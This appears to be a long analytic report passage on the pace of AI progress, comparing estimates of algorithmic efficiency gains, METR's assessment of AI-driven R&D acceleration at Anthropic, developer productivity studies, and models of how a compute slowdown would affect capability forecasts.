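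The best-known study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* from 2024, fitted such a formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in the same years, so the study concluded that compute had mattered more than better algorithms.

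The study's formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula can't properly separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the study, later called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI. With updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

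### A sixfold gain, give or take a lot

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score combined from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Meta's Llama models met this condition within each of three generations, with four sizes per generation, and gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improves each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

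Because *k* sits inside the exponent, small errors in it make a big difference:

| Llama generation used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They distrusted the result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

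Their average figures imply that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points a year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 they measured at the frontier. Capability would grow about 20% more slowly if compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, and about half as fast if compute stopped growing. Both estimates assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without the extra compute.

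Much higher estimates usually measure how fast the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute focused on AI risk, looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute, and found that their efficiency improved 16- to 60-fold a year. Developers who are behind can speed up this kind of progress by training on a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

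### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to trace a 22,000-fold gain to specific inventions. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and sparse models still left the total below 100-fold.

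Training both designs at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss that small models can reach to 29-fold at a lower loss. The Transformer comparison that Epoch AI cites, which comes from an earlier version of the paper, shows the same pattern. The advantage of an early Transformer is 352-fold when extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, as the Chinchilla experiments recommended, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

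That leaves only a 6.5-fold gap from the older estimate. But the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude further in compute, so a small error in the measured slopes would change the result a lot.

### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Suppose the loss (above the lowest level any model could reach) falls in proportion to *F*^(−*a*) with the old method and *F*^(−*b*) with the new one, where *b* is now just an exponent. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to

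*F*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

When *b* is larger than *a*, this factor keeps growing for as long as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything.

In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the advantage of sparse Transformers over the LSTM grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the advantage. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same sparse models have a constant twofold advantage and show no progress at all. (Other studies suggest that the benefit of sparse models grows with scale too, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. One of them estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP.)

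Slower compute growth would directly slow this kind of progress. If the relationship between compute and the Transformer's advantage stays the same, that advantage grows 1.75-fold a year when compute grows fivefold a year, 1.4-fold when compute grows 2.5-fold, and not at all when compute stays flat.

It would also make new methods harder to find. Researchers can easily miss a method that saves 10% in a small test, even if it would save 90% in a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Conversely, some methods that work in small models do nothing in large ones.

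In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. The records show how algorithms improve when scale is fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach combined them with the original GPT-2 and found a gain of 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold when better use of data is included. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at that model size, so even these rates may overstate general progress at a fixed scale.

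In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well. Only mathematical reasoning clearly kept improving at the same compute. These results are hard to reconcile with a sixfold gain every year across all abilities.

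| Source | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models of fixed size, 2019–2026 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores of frontier models | 6 times |
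| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### Gains that need no larger model

Scale-dependence may explain the switch to Transformers but be a poor guide to current progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale-dependence matters little when developers compare each new model with last year's methods rather than with the LSTM.

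Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the developer trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, so most of the gain remains at fixed compute, where it is 2.5-fold. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, though, and he doesn't address whether researchers would have found the 2026 methods without larger experiments.

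Better data is the most obvious improvement that doesn't require a larger model. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would amount to a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. Training data changed much more, from barely filtered web pages to text that developers select, rewrite or generate to teach particular skills. In Patel and Han's experiments, data also accounted for most of the gain.

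Gundlach is less convinced that the text itself improved so much. OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third of the training tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and probably with a poor balance between the amount of text and model size. Gundlach attributes only a two- to fourfold gain to better text and the rest to using it better. This still supports the view that developers can improve without larger models, since better research practice can avoid wasteful training.

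Research practice seems to affect efficiency a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that after allowing for release date and developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of that spread comes from specialization and errors in the data, but weaker projects could still gain a lot by copying better ones.

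The last kind of gain comes from training after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much from it on some science and math benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. The three Claude Sonnet models in Kaplan's data also gained about ten index points at almost the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning may still depend somewhat on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. Forethought expects this dependence but found no conclusive evidence of it.

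### What Anthropic's compute figures change

The best evidence on this dispute came in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. backslashN cites a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

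Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4, released three years earlier, used an estimated 2 × 10^25. If so, compute grew less than fivefold over a period when the usual trend predicts 125-fold growth. Frontier models gained 1.65 points in those three years, at 0.55 points a year. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a fivefold increase in compute would account for only 0.27 of those points. Algorithms and data would account for the other 84%, which implies an efficiency gain of about 15-fold a year. The gain is 9-fold with the highest value of *k* and 57-fold with the lowest.

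If this is roughly right, older inventions that improve with scale can't explain much of the recent progress. Fivefold more compute would have increased the Transformer's advantage only 1.75-fold in total, while the overall efficiency gain was more than 3,000-fold. However, if Opus 4.6 learned from the output of a larger unreleased model, the calculation omits some of the compute needed to make it.

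It also may not apply to other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released up to March 2025 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and warned that progress could slow significantly if compute grew more slowly. The newest frontier model in their data was GPT-4.5, which relied on very large pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 by putting more reinforcement learning into a smaller model. Both findings could therefore be right for the periods they cover.

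If Kaplan is right, forecasts that treat training compute as the main driver of progress overestimate how much a limit on the size of training runs would slow it. In the Opus calculation, freezing training compute would remove about 16% of the growth, rather than the half that Ho and colleagues' average figures imply. These forecasts would also start from compute estimates that are too high, and so understate the contribution of algorithms. For example, if outsiders overestimate a new model's compute threefold and compare the model with one from three years earlier, a true efficiency gain of 8.7-fold a year looks like sixfold.

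Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If so, a chip shortage would slow progress by reducing the number and size of experiments, even if every final training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The size of the largest run would be a poor warning sign, because algorithmic progress could slow before the runs stopped growing, or continue long after.

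### Is there a ceiling?

Algorithmic efficiency must have a ceiling, because no method can learn everything from almost no computation. Nobody has found it, and published guesses about where it lies are very far apart.

Human learning gives a minimum for how much more efficient training algorithms could become. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, though the true number could be a hundred times higher or lower. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10^24 operations. A 10^26 FLOP training run uses a hundred times as many, so algorithms could become at least a hundred times more efficient. Given the uncertainty about the brain, that minimum could be anywhere from no improvement to a 10,000-fold one. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, a hundredfold improvement would take about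 two and a half years and a 10,000-fold improvement about five.

The comparison isn't exact, because evolution shaped the brain before any learning began, which makes human learning look more efficient than it is. Frontier models also know far more than any one person. But there is no evidence that brains learn as efficiently as physics allows, so algorithms could keep improving after they match human efficiency.

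In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use human learning as one way to estimate the distance to the limit. They expect a burst of progress driven by automated research to last for at least several factors of ten, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last for more than one. Physical limits hardly narrow this range. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts them 20 to 30 factors of ten above today's effective compute, but that figure includes gains from better chips and from having many more chips.

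Contests like the speedrun offer a more direct test. If each new record saves less compute than the one before, entrants are probably approaching a limit for models of that size. There is no sign of this so far, and records have recently improved faster. Gundlach thinks efficiency could rise by several more factors of ten before it levels off, especially if entrants are allowed to change the design more radically. Repeating the contest at several sizes would show whether larger models have a higher ceiling, though the ceiling would be hard to estimate from early results, before improvement had clearly begun to slow.

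No one can afford to run such a contest at frontier scale. Developers could get much the same information by retraining a smaller model each year with their newest methods and publishing how much less compute it needs to match the previous year's result. If that saving shrank for several years in a row while research effort kept growing, it would be the first real sign of a limit to algorithmic progress.

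## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI developers are best placed to see how fast their algorithms are improving and how much of the work AI now does. If AI is speeding up AI research, capability could keep growing quickly even when chips and money become scarcer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside look at whether this is happening.

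### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and together did about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

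*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't try out any unreleased models or ask to. It did see their benchmark scores. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, which let it plot unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, which is an acceleration factor (the current rate of capability growth divided by an earlier one) of about 2. METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

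A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that the finding was limited to such tasks when it summarized it as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's other work found that models are much weaker at tasks that need judgment, and the assessment doesn't show that progress on those tasks has doubled.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, so the old slope must have been about 15 points a year. At the old rate, the last 12 months of progress would have taken 23 months.

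### How firm the factor of two is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One of METR's two explanations for the gap between this and 1.9 is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the growth since then look larger than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably the better estimate.

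Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If tuning raises a competitor's score on a benchmark, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and Anthropic's models get too little credit for solving it. The 1.9 figure would then be more accurate. Tests that no developer could have trained for would help settle which explanation is right.

| Analysis of Anthropic's index scores | Acceleration factor |
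|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the change of slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. METR could describe where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check.

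Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right about whether progress has sped up, but it's less convincing about how much, because METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 it got from benchmarks alone. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

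Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for forecasting how long rapid growth can last, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

Progress in Anthropic's public models may be less dramatic than it looks. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. If Anthropic used more compute than its usual trend predicts, later models might fall back to a slower pace. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which is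 nearly the opposite of METR's second reading.

At the old rate of 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 10 points brings every later milestone forward by eight months. Doubling the rate instead halves the time to every milestone, so one that was four years away is now two years away.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, and still found that scores rose 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

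Two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, also give some support to a steeper slope. Both came out after Mythos Preview, so the jump can't explain the difference between them. Kaplan's figures for them imply a rate of 23 points a year, about 1.5 times the old slope. dprkay similarly guesses that the acceleration factor was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist raises a different objection. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and this sped up the whole frontier. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving twice as fast until late 2025, and that change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any unreleased models. Each company seems to have sped up once, at a different time.

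Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have taken longer to produce results at Anthropic. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its total training compute grow faster.

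METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make Anthropic's later acceleration look larger than it is, and that factors other than AI probably played a large role at first. The main disagreement is about 2026. If Anthropic was only catching up on reinforcement learning, its progress should stay at the new rate or slow as those gains run out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, progress should keep getting faster. The recent spurt in Anthropic's unreleased models favors the second explanation, but there are too few of these models to settle the question.

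### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The same calculation gives 1.2 times for an acceleration factor of 1.3, and 2.1 for a factor of 3.

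Anthropic compares its progress with what it would be without AI, rather than with an earlier period. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as Benzinga (2026) summarized it, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were getting too easy for its models.

According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put Anthropic's central estimate closer to the threshold, at just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

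The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In the interviews that METR could quote, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI.

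The split between staff growth and help from AI affects how long the fast pace can last. Anthropic can't keep multiplying its research staff for many years, but help from AI grows as the models improve.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic had published other signs of faster research before METR arrived. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

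Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them. They also probably did little to make the next model more capable.

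Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who was first author of the original time-horizon paper, used a standard formula from economics to estimate what eight times as much code is worth:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* was one half and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If other work were a strict bottleneck, so that extra code was useless without more of that work, output could at most double. Kwa argues that researchers would then have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, so the eightfold increase is evidence against a bottleneck that strict.

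That argument assumes people only write code that is worth their time. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun, and AI can be wordy. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a roughly twofold gain in research output.

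Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at that point, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Merged code should also meet some standard of quality. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says that developers at good companies remain responsible for what they submit even if AI wrote it. But Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, so reviewers may be stretched.

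Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. He uses a formula that accounts for both researchers' output and compute, and finds that 2.8 times as much output from researchers would make progress 1.8 times as fast. METR's later estimates imply a similar figure, 1.7, but both figures depend on guesses.

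### What AI still does badly

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others. In one test, a model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task is close to ideal for AI because the goal is fixed in advance and the score is easy to check.

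Models do less well at choosing what to try. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

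An experiment on a complete research project gave a similar result. Anthropic asked agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

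In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures that track the process more directly than code does: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the research measure is meant to show whether AI is shifting from collaborating with people to leading, for example by choosing research directions. Compute is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. If other developers reported the same measures, outsiders could see whether growing use of AI comes before faster progress.

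### Why people misjudge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. By October, the average answer for the best internal model was 12 times as much in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

It's unclear what such an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the March figure were literally true, Anthropic should be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

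People also can't observe how long the same job would have taken without AI, so they have to guess. METR tested such guesses in a trial between February and June 2025. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by more than 40%.

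If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of four times would fall to 2.8 times. But part of the error in the trial came from inexperience with AI tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began another trial with more developers and newer tools, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the results suggest that recent models speed developers up. But METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that the new data do not reliably show by how much.

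Developers have become reluctant to work without AI, which makes the trial's results less reliable. Some refused to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds the first half, the trial will show no effect. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also run several agents at once, so they can finish more tasks even when each one takes as long as before.

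Surveys can also make AI's effect look too small. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that the risk of its models automating research was very low. In May, METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

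Even an accurate answer about personal productivity wouldn't show how fast models improve. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. A 12-fold gain in personal productivity is therefore consistent with a twofold gain in the rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that progress could double only if researchers worked perhaps ten times faster.

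### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented, so neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had given it as much before. Evidence from a second company would be especially useful because it could show whether AI is speeding up research in general or Anthropic was just catching up.

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so their models should be improving faster than in 2025 too. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster this year, but nostalgebraist sees only one break in OpenAI's ECI scores, in 2024. If the scores aren't just lagging, help from AI may matter less than METR thinks.

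OpenAI has also published figures on how much its researchers use AI. According to dprkay, who read them off a chart, spending on tokens per researcher doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026. It reached $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile, probably calculated at the prices customers pay. These figures don't measure how much research the spending produced.

Growth that fast can't last long. A doubling every 36 days would multiply spending a thousandfold in a year, to $7.5 million a day for that researcher. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of its prices, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the bill becomes too high. After that, researchers could get more help from AI only as models became cheaper or better, or as OpenAI gave them a larger share of its chips.

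## Formal models of slowdown and speed-up

The way chips, researchers and algorithms combine determines how much a chip shortage would slow AI progress and how much automated research would speed it up. Economists and AI researchers have modeled both cases, mostly with the same equation for research, in which improvements get harder to find as earlier ones accumulate. They disagree about whether developers can overcome this difficulty only with more chips, or also with more and better automated researchers.

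### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues started from two assumptions. One is that a model's time horizon *Y* depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The other is that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that each improvement takes more experiments than the last. If *E* is experiment compute,

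growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *λ* sets how much extra experiment compute helps, and *β* sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If *E* stays the same, the right-hand side shrinks as *A* grows, so algorithmic progress slows. Progress stays steady only if *E*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*, and it therefore settles at

growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

These growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year is twice as fast as twofold growth. If *λ*/*β* is 1, a developer that triples its experiment compute every year also triples its algorithmic efficiency every year.

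Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by *s*%. Then

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the developer's research compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. In this model, that is possible only if *s* stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

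These equations include no human or AI researchers, so the model excludes runaway automation by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that included human researchers and gave them about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth still slowed the horizon's growth by 45%, compared with 50% without them, because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year.

AI systems that do research would make a bigger difference. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and AI raises the growth of total research labour from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. With the same parameters, the time horizon would grow 55% faster, and halving compute growth would then slow it by only 28%.

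### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To test whether *s* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but hardly in method. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

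If *s* is constant, the points for each family should lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an *R*² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. Adjusting for this raised *R*² to 0.949.

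The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A slightly bending curve fitted even better, at 0.972. If the bend is real, extra compute helps less and less, and a slowdown would delay long horizons more than the main model predicts.

The test supports only the link between training compute and time horizon, not the more doubtful assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

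### What a compute slowdown would do to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection, which runs to 2030, implies that OpenAI's compute will keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. For years after 2030, they assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue.

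With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on the same tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the remaining growth happens at the slow rate. In the version with the bending curve, AI would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

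The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, so its dates are too late if the current pace lasts. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026. The table shows how long those doublings would take, assuming the current doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to fourfold growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
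|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 5.4 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 7.2 months | 19 months |
| 1.4 times | 15 months | 39 months |

Even if compute growth fell to twofold a year right away, month-long tasks would arrive in mid-2028, earlier than in the original forecast without any slowdown. They would probably arrive somewhat sooner, because the table's date assumes that algorithmic progress slows immediately, while in the model it takes months to adjust to a change in experiment compute.

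The recent speed-up doesn't fit the model, though. Before it, OpenAI's compute and time horizon both grew a little over threefold a year. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, so the model implies that compute should be growing about tenfold too, but Epoch AI's figures show OpenAI's computing power growing fourfold. Something else has sped up progress, perhaps better returns from reinforcement learning or help from AI researchers. The table depends on the assumption that this extra boost would shrink in proportion when compute growth slows.

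### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra worked backwards from the rate of progress. She concluded that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate, as METR's estimate roughly suggests, it must be supplying about ten times as much research labour.

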